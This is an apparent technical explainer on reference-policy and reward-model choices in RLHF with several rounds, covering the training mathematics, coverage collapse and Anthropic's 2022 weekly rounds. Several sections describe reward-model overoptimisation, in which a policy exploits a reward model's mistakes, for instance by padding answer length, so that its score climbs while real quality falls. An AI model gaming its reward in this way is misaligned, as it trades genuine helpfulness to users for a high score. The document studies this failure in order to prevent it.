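# Reference and Reward-Model Choices in Multi-Round RLHF Pipelines

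## The training loop and its three model choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. It comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about senators, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. A model that had been through the later training stages answered in two sentences.

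Developers usually start by writing good answers for the model to imitate, but this only gets them part of the way, because much of what people want from an answer is hard to specify. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, since there are no objective criteria for whether a response is funny. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that raters struggle to give accurate absolute scores and find it easier to pick the better of two responses. RLHF therefore uses comparisons instead of absolute scores.

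In each round of training, developers collect preference data, update the model that scores responses, and train a new language model against it. They rarely stop after one round. As of 2026, according to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds, and the developers of the most complex models have not released full details.

### One round

A round begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers get it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model to imitate example responses. The result can be viewed as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

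*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the following steps. The developers take a prompt x and sample two responses from the SFT model. A labeller prefers one response, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that produces the score.

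To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers one response depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model means making the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

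Bradley-Terry loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Only gaps enter the loss, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

The last step trains the policy, π, to produce responses that score well. Developers do not simply maximise the score. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a second model, the reference policy π_ref:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

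The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, in nats (units of natural logarithm). To estimate it, the training code samples many responses from π, subtracts each response's log-probability under π_ref from its log-probability under π, and averages the differences. If π has become e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the reference to give some response, that response contributes 10 nats, and at β = 0.05 the penalty lowers its reward by half a point. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

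The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits the size of each update by comparing the policy with a very recent copy of itself. This copy, called the "old" policy, is easy to confuse with the reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explaining that the old policy controls how fast the model changes and only indirectly how far it ends up from its starting point.

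Some developers use rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead. They sample several responses, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune on it. In its plain form, the fine-tuning loss doesn't include a reference model, so only the starting point and the amount of training constrain the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy and the reference. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

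DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

The reference π_ref now appears in both denominators of the loss. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. The loss has no explicit KL term, but changing π_ref still changes the loss on the same comparisons.

Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Later recipes use far more data and more stages.

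### What changes in the second round

In the first round, the SFT model generates the responses that labellers compare, provides the starting weights for training, and serves as the reference. The reward model often starts from it too. Nobody has to choose a model for each role, because the SFT model is the only candidate.

After that round there are two, the SFT model and the new policy, and the number grows with every further round. The developers have to pick a starting checkpoint, whose weights training begins from. They have to pick a reference. And they have to decide what to do with a reward model that has only seen responses from the SFT model. Reports often run the starting checkpoint and the reference together, though nothing in the mathematics ties them. All four pairings are possible in round two:

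| Training starts from | Reference | KL from the reference at the first step | What the penalty restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT model | First SFT model | Zero | All movement away from the SFT model; round one survives only through the data and the reward model |
| Round-one policy | First SFT model | Whatever round one built up | Total movement over both rounds |
| Round-one policy | Round-one policy | Zero | Movement within round two only |
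| First SFT model | Round-one policy | Above zero | Distance from the round-one policy, so the penalty pulls training towards it |

The difference between the second and third rows matters even when both runs start from identical weights. DPO scales each comparison's gradient by σ of how much the policy favors the rejected response over the chosen one, relative to the reference. If the reference is reset to the starting policy, every policy-to-reference ratio equals one, so every comparison begins with a factor of one half, regardless of what earlier rounds taught. If training starts from the round-one policy but keeps the SFT model as reference, the factors reflect round one's training. Pairs that the model learned to rank correctly in that round begin below one half, and pairs it still gets wrong begin above.

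A report that states only that each round "started from the previous model" therefore doesn't specify the reference model. Lambert writes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, so a reader cannot safely assume the usual practice.

Developers have more options for the reward model than for the other two models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes these options for a loop in which each round's policy generates the next round's comparisons. Developers can retrain the reward model on only the newest comparisons, on everything collected so far, or on a fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds. They can also keep the earlier reward models and average their scores, take the lowest score, or average their weights. The paper considers starting the policy from the SFT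 model, from the last policy, or from a point between the last policy and the weights that policy started from. In runs that start from such a point, the penalty is on movement away from it, so the starting checkpoint and the reference change together, and comparing runs cannot separate their effects.

### Three meanings of drift

Writers on RLHF use "drift" and "shift" for at least three different things, and a method that prevents one may have no effect on the others.

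Policy drift is the cumulative movement of the policy away from the first SFT model. KL divergence measures the size of this movement but not whether it made the policy better or worse, so a policy that has improved a great deal has also drifted. Drift can be very large. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 training runs, in which the average ratio between the trained and the initial policy's probabilities passed e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

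Reward-model mismatch is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) treats it as a common problem in RLHF when the reward model was trained on another policy's responses. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training a flexible network on very limited feedback, which leads it to assign wrong values to inputs outside its training data. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct the mismatch without reducing policy drift.

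Regression is the loss of a particular skill or behaviour the model used to have, and it shows up on a test of that skill. InstructGPT regressed on public language benchmarks, so its developers added a pretraining term to the objective. Lambert's book describes a more severe case in a street-navigation task. After supervised fine-tuning on instructions with absolute directions (north, east), a model's accuracy with relative directions (left, right) fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, whereas reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%.

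Policy drift and regression seem to be related. Lambert reports an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence from the initial model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting on old tasks with an R² of 0.96. This gives some reason to expect that keeping a policy near an early reference protects old skills, but measuring KL does not replace testing them. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and that a policy can also accumulate KL in ways that don't affect reward.

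### Overoptimisation

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained hard enough against it will exploit the places where the two disagree. The reward-model score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Length is the standard example. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length stops being useful. Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its labels. As the policy moved away from its initial state, the large model's score rose and then fell, following R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence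 and a and b are fitted constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 as judge, even though they train no separate reward model.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty acted only like stopping early. At a given distance from the initial model, policies trained with the penalty scored no better with the judge than policies trained without it, though the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Renewing the reward model looks more promising in theory. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round, provided that the constants stay the same from round to round and the distances add up. Both conditions are assumptions that Gao and colleagues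 left for others to test.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, increasing by about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the results fit the predicted dependence on data well, although for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fits about equally well. The 0.7 figure should not be used as a setting for PPO, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for a given gain than picking the best of several samples does. The proof also assumes that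 developers choose which responses to compare without any information about their quality, whereas in multi-round training, responses from the second round on come from a policy already shaped by earlier labels. The paper leaves such adaptive collection to future work.

### Where the evidence comes from

Theory gives exact statements about the objective, usually for a policy that optimises it perfectly, and sometimes under assumptions that a second round breaks.

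Company reports describe training at full scale with human labellers, but they rarely vary one model choice while holding the rest constant. Even a direct comparison may mix several changes. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers clearly preferred models from repeated rounds to models trained on a static dataset, but also that the repeated-round model had about 20% more data and better training settings. Open recipes such as that of Dong and colleagues come with published code and data, so others can rerun them, but human feedback is too expensive for most open projects, so a trained preference model supplies the labels.

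Controlled experiments isolate single choices, but on much smaller models. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Gao and colleagues used policies of up to 6 billion parameters and a single round. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter judge but trained no policy; they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed one. All three relied on simulated judges, which don't reproduce human fatigue or changes in preference. Simulated judges also leave out the error that arises when the label a person gives differs from what that person intended, which Gao and colleagues consider the main limitation of their own work.

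## What theory says about a fixed and a moving reference

When every round reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the final policy depends only on the latest reward model if the reference stays at the first SFT model. If the reference instead moves to the previous round's policy each time, the final policy depends on the sum of all the reward models so far.

### The optimum of one round

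Take a single prompt x. The objective is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into:

−β · average of log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The inner denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives one:

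π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective now equals β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so π* is the best policy. Any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π*.

The optimum multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(reward/β). At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², or about 7.4. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that, because of this multiplication, a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at the optimum, whatever its reward.

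### How rounds add up

Call the first SFT model π_0 and the reward model of round t r_t, and keep β the same throughout. With a fixed reference, round T solves the same problem as round one with a different reward, so (writing ∝ for "equal up to normalisation"):

Fixed reference: π_T ∝ π_0 · exp( r_T / β )

The earlier reward models have no direct effect on the policy, but they influenced r_T by affecting which responses the labellers saw.

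With a moving reference, round one gives π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r_1/β). Round two starts its formula from π_1 and multiplies by exp(r_2/β), round three multiplies the result by exp(r_3/β), and so on:

Moving reference: π_T ∝ π_0 · exp( (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) / β )

Shu and colleagues prove this for a reward that never changes, where the sum is T·r. The same substitution extends the proof to changing rewards. An error in r_1 therefore stays in the moving-reference policy until later reward models cancel it. Under a fixed reference, the error disappears once the developers replace r_1 with a reward model that lacks it.

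The sum equals T times the average reward model, so the moving-reference policy is the one that a single round from π_0 would produce with the average of all T reward models and a penalty of β/T. Wolf and colleagues consider averaging as one way to combine reward models, and it dampens errors that differ from round to round. The weaker penalty works against this because it lets the policy move further towards whatever the average scores highly, including any mistake that all the reward models share. To get the averaging without the weaker penalty, developers would have to use a penalty of Tβ in each of the T rounds.

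A drawback of a fixed reference is that it drops correct lessons from earlier rounds as readily as wrong ones. Suppose labellers in round one marked down some fault, and the developers trained round three's reward model only on newer comparisons in which the fault never came up. The fixed-reference policy would then show the fault as often as the SFT model does. Keeping the old comparisons in the reward model's training data therefore matters more with a fixed reference than with a moving one.

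The same formulas hold for DPO, where r_t is the reward implied by the best fit to round t's comparisons. Developers who reset the reference to the newly trained policy and then train again on the same comparisons count those comparisons twice.

### An example with two responses

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and π_0 gives A with probability 0.2. Let β = 0.5, and let the reward model score A one point above B. One round multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, from 0.25 to 1.85, which raises its probability to 0.65. The table shows this case and two others in which round two's reward model scores the responses differently from round one's.

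| A's reward minus B's in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of A, fixed reference | Probability of A, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.93, 0.99 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
| 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.65, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.20 |

In the second row, new comparisons show that A and B are equally good, and the reward model now gives them equal scores. The fixed-reference policy returns to 0.2. The moving-reference policy stays at 0.65 because equal scores leave its odds unchanged. To bring it back to 0.2, round two's reward model would have to score B one point above A, which would be an error of the same size in the other direction.

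The third row is less worrying for a moving reference, because B is better by half a point and each round corrects part of the original error. By round four the moving-reference policy also gives A with probability 0.08. Old errors therefore last longest where later reward models score the responses almost equally. That could easily happen with differences in tone or length that the labellers don't much care about.

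The first row also shows how the KL logged during training can mislead. With a moving reference, the logged KL from the current reference would be 0.47 nats at the end of round one, 0.23 after round two and 0.04 after round three. The policy would seem to have nearly stopped moving, although it would by then be 1.54 nats from π_0.

These results assume that each round reaches its optimum, which real training rarely does. PPO and DPO runs stop after a limited number of steps, so the result also depends on the starting checkpoint, which neither formula includes. In the second row, a run that kept π_0 as the reference but started round two from the round-one policy would begin at 0.65 and move towards 0.2. If it stopped early, it would end between the two, so a fixed reference can also leave old errors in place. The example also assumes that raising the probability of A on this prompt doesn't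 affect other prompts, and that the later reward models score both responses accurately. Accurate scoring gets harder as training goes on, because a policy that gives A 99% of the time produces very few comparisons that involve B.

### Two objectives

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, treat the choice of reference as a choice between two objectives. They describe training with a fixed reference as searching inside a KL ball centred on π_0. The objective penalises KL divergence from π_0 but sets no hard limit on it. Even so, the optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as π_0, so its divergence cannot exceed its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the divergence is at most 2 nats, however many rounds the developers run.

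With a moving reference, the same bound applies to each round but not to the total. The procedure becomes a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method from the early 1980s that improves a solution in steps and penalises each step for its distance from the current solution. When this method is applied to policies with KL divergence as the distance, it is called policy mirror descent, and each step multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β). If the reward stays the same, the policies converge on the highest-scoring responses that π_0 can produce. The penalty then affects the size of the steps but not where they end, so the developers are in effect maximising the reward without a penalty.

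Xiong and colleagues motivate the unpenalised objective with mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and the reward is easier to interpret than in chat. They expect a moving reference to do better on the trained task and a fixed one to protect other skills. A later section compares this prediction with controlled experiments.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, develops the theory of repeated rounds under a fixed reference, π_0. Each round fits a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and then computes the optimal policy against π_0. The developers also choose a second policy that differs from the first where the reward model is most uncertain, without moving too far from it in KL divergence. Labellers then compare one response from each policy to provide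 data for the next round.

The analysis assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. After roughly d log d rounds, with high probability, at least one round has produced a policy within ε of the best achievable value of the penalised objective. The total number of comparisons grows as d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. It also grows steeply with the scale of the rewards, presumably because labellers who nearly always pick the same response reveal little about how much better it is. Raising the bound on the reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the required comparisons by about 870. Developers can start without a broad dataset because the second policy explores. The theorem doesn't identify which round produced the good policy, so they need a validation set to find it.

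The proof depends on the fixed reference. With a fixed reference, a policy falls short of the ideal one only because of errors in the current reward model, measured on both policies' responses, so more data can correct the mistakes of earlier rounds. According to the 2023 paper, methods that use the last round's policy as the reference have a different target. Each round keeps the policy close to the previous one, but the accumulated reward estimates come to dominate the final policy.

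A pipeline can, however, move in steps and keep the fixed target. Xiong and colleagues consider rejection sampling, which here means drawing candidates from π_0 and keeping each one with a probability that depends on its reward. When the average sample falls one point short of the best and β = 0.1, the procedure accepts only about 0.00004 of the candidates. They instead pass through a series of intermediate policies with gradually weaker penalties. Eleven steps are enough to raise the acceptance rate in each step above 0.36, and the last policy is still π_0 · exp(r/β), normalised. The method works because the developers decide in advance how far to go.

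### Coverage collapse and the case for resets

If the reward never changes, resetting the reference T times with a penalty of β leads to the same optimum as keeping π_0 as the reference with a penalty of β/T. Resets can then only help training reach that optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this help matters a great deal, because gradient training with a weak penalty and a fixed reference can get stuck for a very long time.

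The argument depends on coverage, which measures how readily a policy produces optimal responses, meaning those with the highest possible reward. For a given prompt, coverage is one divided by the probability that the policy produces an optimal response, and a policy's overall coverage is the average over prompts. A coverage of 5 on a prompt means the policy needs five samples on average to produce an optimal response, so lower is better. Coverage matters in training because the policy learns from its own samples. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a batch with no correct answers gives no reward signal.

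Coverage can get worse even as the average reward rises. Suppose a policy gives the best response (reward 1) with probability 0.15, a good one (0.9) with probability 0.75 and a bad one (0) with probability 0.10, for an average reward of 0.825. Plain gradient ascent changes each response's logit, the number from which the model computes its probability, in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The best response's logit changes by +0.026, the good one's by +0.056 and the bad one's by −0.083. A response gains probability only if its change exceeds the probability-weighted average change, here +0.038, so the best response becomes less likely. It has a higher reward than the good response, but it is so much rarer that its logit rises more slowly. In this small example, the loss is slight and soon reverses.

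Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which PPO builds. They construct a problem in which the initial model has a coverage of at most 6, and prove that to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, REINFORCE must first pass through a policy whose coverage is exponential in 1/√ε. The number of training steps is at least proportional to that coverage, so dividing ε by four doubles the exponent in this lower bound.

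The theorem holds for every ε up to 1/64, every learning rate up to 1/5 and any strength of KL penalty towards the initial model, including none. The gradients are exact and every response has its own parameter, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes the collapse. But the theorem is an existence result about one constructed problem with a single prompt, so it doesn't show that a typical language-model run collapses. The researchers expect the effect to persist in practice because their construction is so simple, which is a reasonable but unproven guess.

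A penalty towards the initial model fails here. The policy can come within ε of the maximum reward only if β is no higher than about ε, and a penalty that weak starts to pull the policy back only after its coverage has become exponentially bad. According to Huang and colleagues, online versions of DPO that keep the initial model in the denominator face the same risk.

Resets allow a strong penalty at every step, which keeps each target close to the current policy and relatively easy to reach. The steps add up by the accumulation formula. If the developers solve every step exactly, the probability of an optimal response never falls, and after T resets the shortfall is at most β · log(C)/T, where C is the initial model's coverage. If their solutions are approximate but accurate enough, the bound becomes β · log(2C)/T, and on most prompts every intermediate policy produces an optimal response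 at least half as often as the initial model did.

These bounds are far from ordinary practice. With C = 6 and β = 0.5, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1/64 takes 80 resets, and each step must end within about 0.00000008 nats of its target. That precision is a sufficient condition, and training may well succeed with much less. Huang and colleagues note, however, that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch. In their illustration, on a modified version of the constructed problem, they reset every 100 steps and avoided REINFORCE's long plateau.

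In this theory, a reset replaces the reference and draws new responses from the current policy, while the reward stays the same. Developers could therefore do many resets within a single round, between one reward-model refresh and the next, so 80 resets don't require 80 rounds of human labelling.

The researchers also bound the total number of gradient steps for a simplified PPO without clipping (PPO's usual limit on how far an update can shift a response's probability). The bound grows with C/ε³ instead of exponentially if the policy only adjusts weights on fixed features and the reward is linear in the same features. In a second analysis, they add clipping and find that it limits the noise from responses whose probability has changed a lot. Unlike a strong KL penalty, clipping alone does not keep the optimisation problem easy, so PPO's comparison with its "old" policy cannot replace a reset.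 Similar guarantees hold for simplified versions of the methods behind some recent models. A later section describes how those models use resets.

Sampling gives another reason to update the policy that generates the responses. Shu and colleagues compare drawing all samples from π_0 with drawing the same number in batches from successive policies, and show that the batches are at least as likely to produce a useful response. Suppose such a response initially has a 1% probability and scores one point above every other response, with β = 0.5. Twenty-four samples from π_0 include it 21% of the time. Three batches of eight, with an exact update after each of the first two, include it 98% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the updates being exact. Eight samples at 1% contain the response only 8% of the time, and training on a batch that lacks it may not make it any more likely.

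### When the reward model is wrong

Both arguments for resets take the reward as given, so they do not address a flawed reward model. Huang and colleagues assume a bounded reward that the algorithm observes directly, and they define an optimal response as one that maximises it. Shu and colleagues write about answers that a program can verify. Developers want the maximum reward when the checker is dependable, but with a learned reward model, the theorems guarantee progress towards whatever response that model scores highest, which may be one that exploits its mistakes.

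Repeated resets can turn small reward errors into large ones. Suppose two responses are equally good, π_0 gives them equal probability, and the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.5, one round against π_0 makes the odds 1.22 to 1. After 20 rounds with a reset after each, the odds are about 55 to 1. A fixed reference with a penalty 20 times weaker would give the same odds, so the damage comes from the total optimization against the reward model, not from resetting itself. If the reward model is refreshed between resets and the new version doesn't repeat the mistake, the odds stop growing, but they shrink only if a later reward model scores the other response higher.

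## Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022

OpenAI's first RLHF projects used a model from before reinforcement learning as the reference and repeated the rounds irregularly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) penalizes KL divergence from the original language model and periodically retrains the reward model when labelling continues during training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained four generations of reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. Each generation used all the labels collected so far, which grew from about 11,000 comparisons to about 65,000, and nearly a quarter of the final set included a summary from a PPO policy. Every PPO policy the paper lists started from a supervised model that also served as its reference, though a newer supervised model replaced the first partway through. The researchers say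 they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, says the rounds could be repeated continuously, but most of its comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies. It also used a single SFT model as both starting checkpoint and reference.

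*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its reward model (which the paper calls a preference model) and policy roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the new policies, and their choices between responses became comparison data for the next round. The main policies had 52 billion parameters and predate the release of Claude, so the paper is not evidence of how Anthropic trains Claude today.

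### Context distillation

Anthropic started from a prompt made of sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless, whereas OpenAI had started from answers written by people. A pretrained model given this prompt tends to respond in the same way. Context distillation trains that behaviour into the weights, so the model no longer needs the prompt.

The researchers first placed the prompt before many passages. Half came from the pretraining data, and half were questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, formatted as conversations with a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. They ran the pretrained 52B model over these passages and, at each position after the prompt, stored the 50 most probable next tokens with their probabilities. Then they removed the prompt and trained the model to reproduce the stored probabilities from the passage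 alone. The loss was the KL divergence between the stored and new predictions over 51 categories, one for each of the 50 tokens and one for all other tokens. Training used 350 million tokens. The loss fell very low for the 52B model because it was learning to reproduce its own predictions.

The context-distilled model performs about as well as the plain model with the prompt. The researchers describe context distillation as closer to prompting than to InstructGPT's supervised stage, and say they fine-tune purely through reinforcement learning. The context-distilled model has the same role in Anthropic's pipeline as the first SFT model has in other pipelines.

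### A new policy each week

Each week, the researchers trained a new policy from the context-distilled checkpoint. The previous week's policy contributed only the responses that crowdworkers had compared. The researchers call this "online" training but note that they "retrain a new model per iteration", whereas the term usually means that one model keeps learning as data arrives.

The policy's reward included the usual KL penalty, with coefficient λ and reference π_0. The paper defines π_0 as the initial policy but does not name a checkpoint next to the formula, so identifying the reference takes a small inference. The policies start from context-distilled models, which a footnote describes as the initial snapshots of all the RLHF models. If every run starts there and π_0 is the policy at the start of the run, then π_0 is the context-distilled model in every round. A plot of the online runs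 supports this reading, since it measures progress from an initial snapshot labeled as the 52B context-distilled model. Anthropic therefore used a fixed reference, and each week's run started from that same model.

Each policy started fresh, so KL could not build up over the five weeks. The next policy also inherited no weights from a run that went wrong, although the comparisons that run generated could still affect the next reward model. However, each policy had to relearn everything from earlier rounds, which takes more compute than continuing from the previous policy.

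The researchers say that they did not explore the alternative of continuing to update a single policy and a single reward model. The paper therefore shows that fresh starts can work at this scale, but not that they work better than continued updates.

### A very weak penalty

The KL penalty's coefficient, λ, was 0.001. KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 off the reward. In the paper's conversion to Elo, the rating system from chess, one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so a penalty of that size was worth less than about 17. A model that is 17 points ahead wins about 52.5% of comparisons. The researchers write that the penalty probably had a very minor effect during most of training and might be unnecessary.

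Other developers penalised KL divergence from the reference model far more heavily than Anthropic did. Stiennon and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, and their two final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from the supervised model, so the penalties were 0.7 and 0.9 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. Both groups and Anthropic trained their reward models to predict the log-odds of a person's choice, so the units of reward are roughly comparable.

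With a coefficient this small, the previous section's formula for the optimal policy is a poor guide to where Anthropic's policies ended up. At the optimum, scoring 0.01 higher than another response would multiply a response's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and no run came near that. The policies stayed close to the context-distilled model because they started there and trained for a limited time, with a learning rate of 1% of the pretraining rate and with PPO's clipping. If Anthropic had continued training the previous week's policy instead of starting afresh, a fixed reference with this λ would hardly have slowed the drift. The paper provides good evidence about fresh starts and reward-model refresh, but very little about which reference to choose.

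The training curves support the same conclusion. For much of each run, the reward gain was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the KL. The researchers explain this with a series expansion. If training moves the policy a small distance δ, the KL divergence grows with δ² because it starts at its minimum, zero. The reward grows with δ because the initial policy has not been optimised for reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. For example, suppose a policy has gained 2 points of reward by the time it has moved 25 nats. The gain is then 0.4 · √KL, and subtracting a penalty of 0.001 · KL leaves a total that keeps rising until 40,000 nats. The square-root pattern would surely break down long before that, but at the distances Anthropic's policies covered, the penalty was far too weak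 to stop them.

The condition about the initial policy held every week because every run began from a model with no prior reinforcement learning. A run that continued from the previous week's policy would start from a model already optimised against a similar reward model, so its early gains would probably be smaller. The researchers also conjecture that the square-root region might mark where training only selects among behaviours the model already has, and that a departure from the pattern might indicate new ones.

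When given no worked examples, the larger RLHF models did better than the plain language models on six of seven standard tests, even though such a weak penalty might have let them lose some of their earlier skills. The tests covered question answering, common sense, trivia and story completion, and the exception was a trivia test. Smaller models got worse after RLHF. Anthropic did not use the pretraining term that InstructGPT had needed. The researchers think size helps because larger models forget less during fine-tuning.

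### Refreshing the reward model

Anthropic made weekly updates because its reward models were least reliable on the best responses. Their accuracy dropped when both responses in a pair had high scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one model while monitoring the other's scores. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which is consistent with overoptimisation. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers acknowledge that the two models could share mistakes that the test would miss, since both halves of the data came from the same source.

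Anthropic's researchers suspected that the cause was too little data on high-scoring responses. Policies trained to score well produce such responses, so they deployed their best policies, collected comparisons of the responses, and mixed these with all the earlier data. They trained new reward models on the mixture, and then new policies against those reward models. The paper describes the reward models, too, as retrained from scratch. This presumably means from the checkpoint before human feedback, since each reward model was first pretrained as usual and then trained on comparisons derived from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

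The comparisons come from three periods:

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Context-distilled model, usually the best of 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF policies | 22,000 | None |

In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with something and picked the better of two responses at each turn. In red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse one. Rejection sampling here used a reward model trained on the base data to choose which sample to show, and involved no fine-tuning. The online comparisons were added to the older data, and after five weeks they made up about 19% of the helpfulness data.

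Reinforcement learning also lowers a policy's entropy, so its responses become less varied. If crowdworkers had seen only the latest policy, they would often have had to choose between two similar answers. Anthropic therefore deployed several models at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different weeks, and some were trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers thought this only partly solved the problem, but it also let them compare the models as they went along. From pairs that span different weeks, the reward model can learn how newer responses differ from older ones, which it cannot learn from pairs produced by a single policy.

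### Evidence that the refresh helped

The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices on held-out base comparisons, 70% on rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% on online comparisons. The researchers take the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart, and it makes them optimistic about online training. The figures don't show that the refresh made the reward model more accurate, because they don't include the accuracy on online comparisons of a reward model trained without online comparisons. The decline may also have other causes. The online set was the smallest, and when two responses are almost equally good, people's choices are close to random and no reward model can predict them well.

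The paper also shows that the final reward model scored the online responses higher than the base responses. This is weaker evidence, because the policies that wrote the online responses were trained to maximise scores from very similar reward models.

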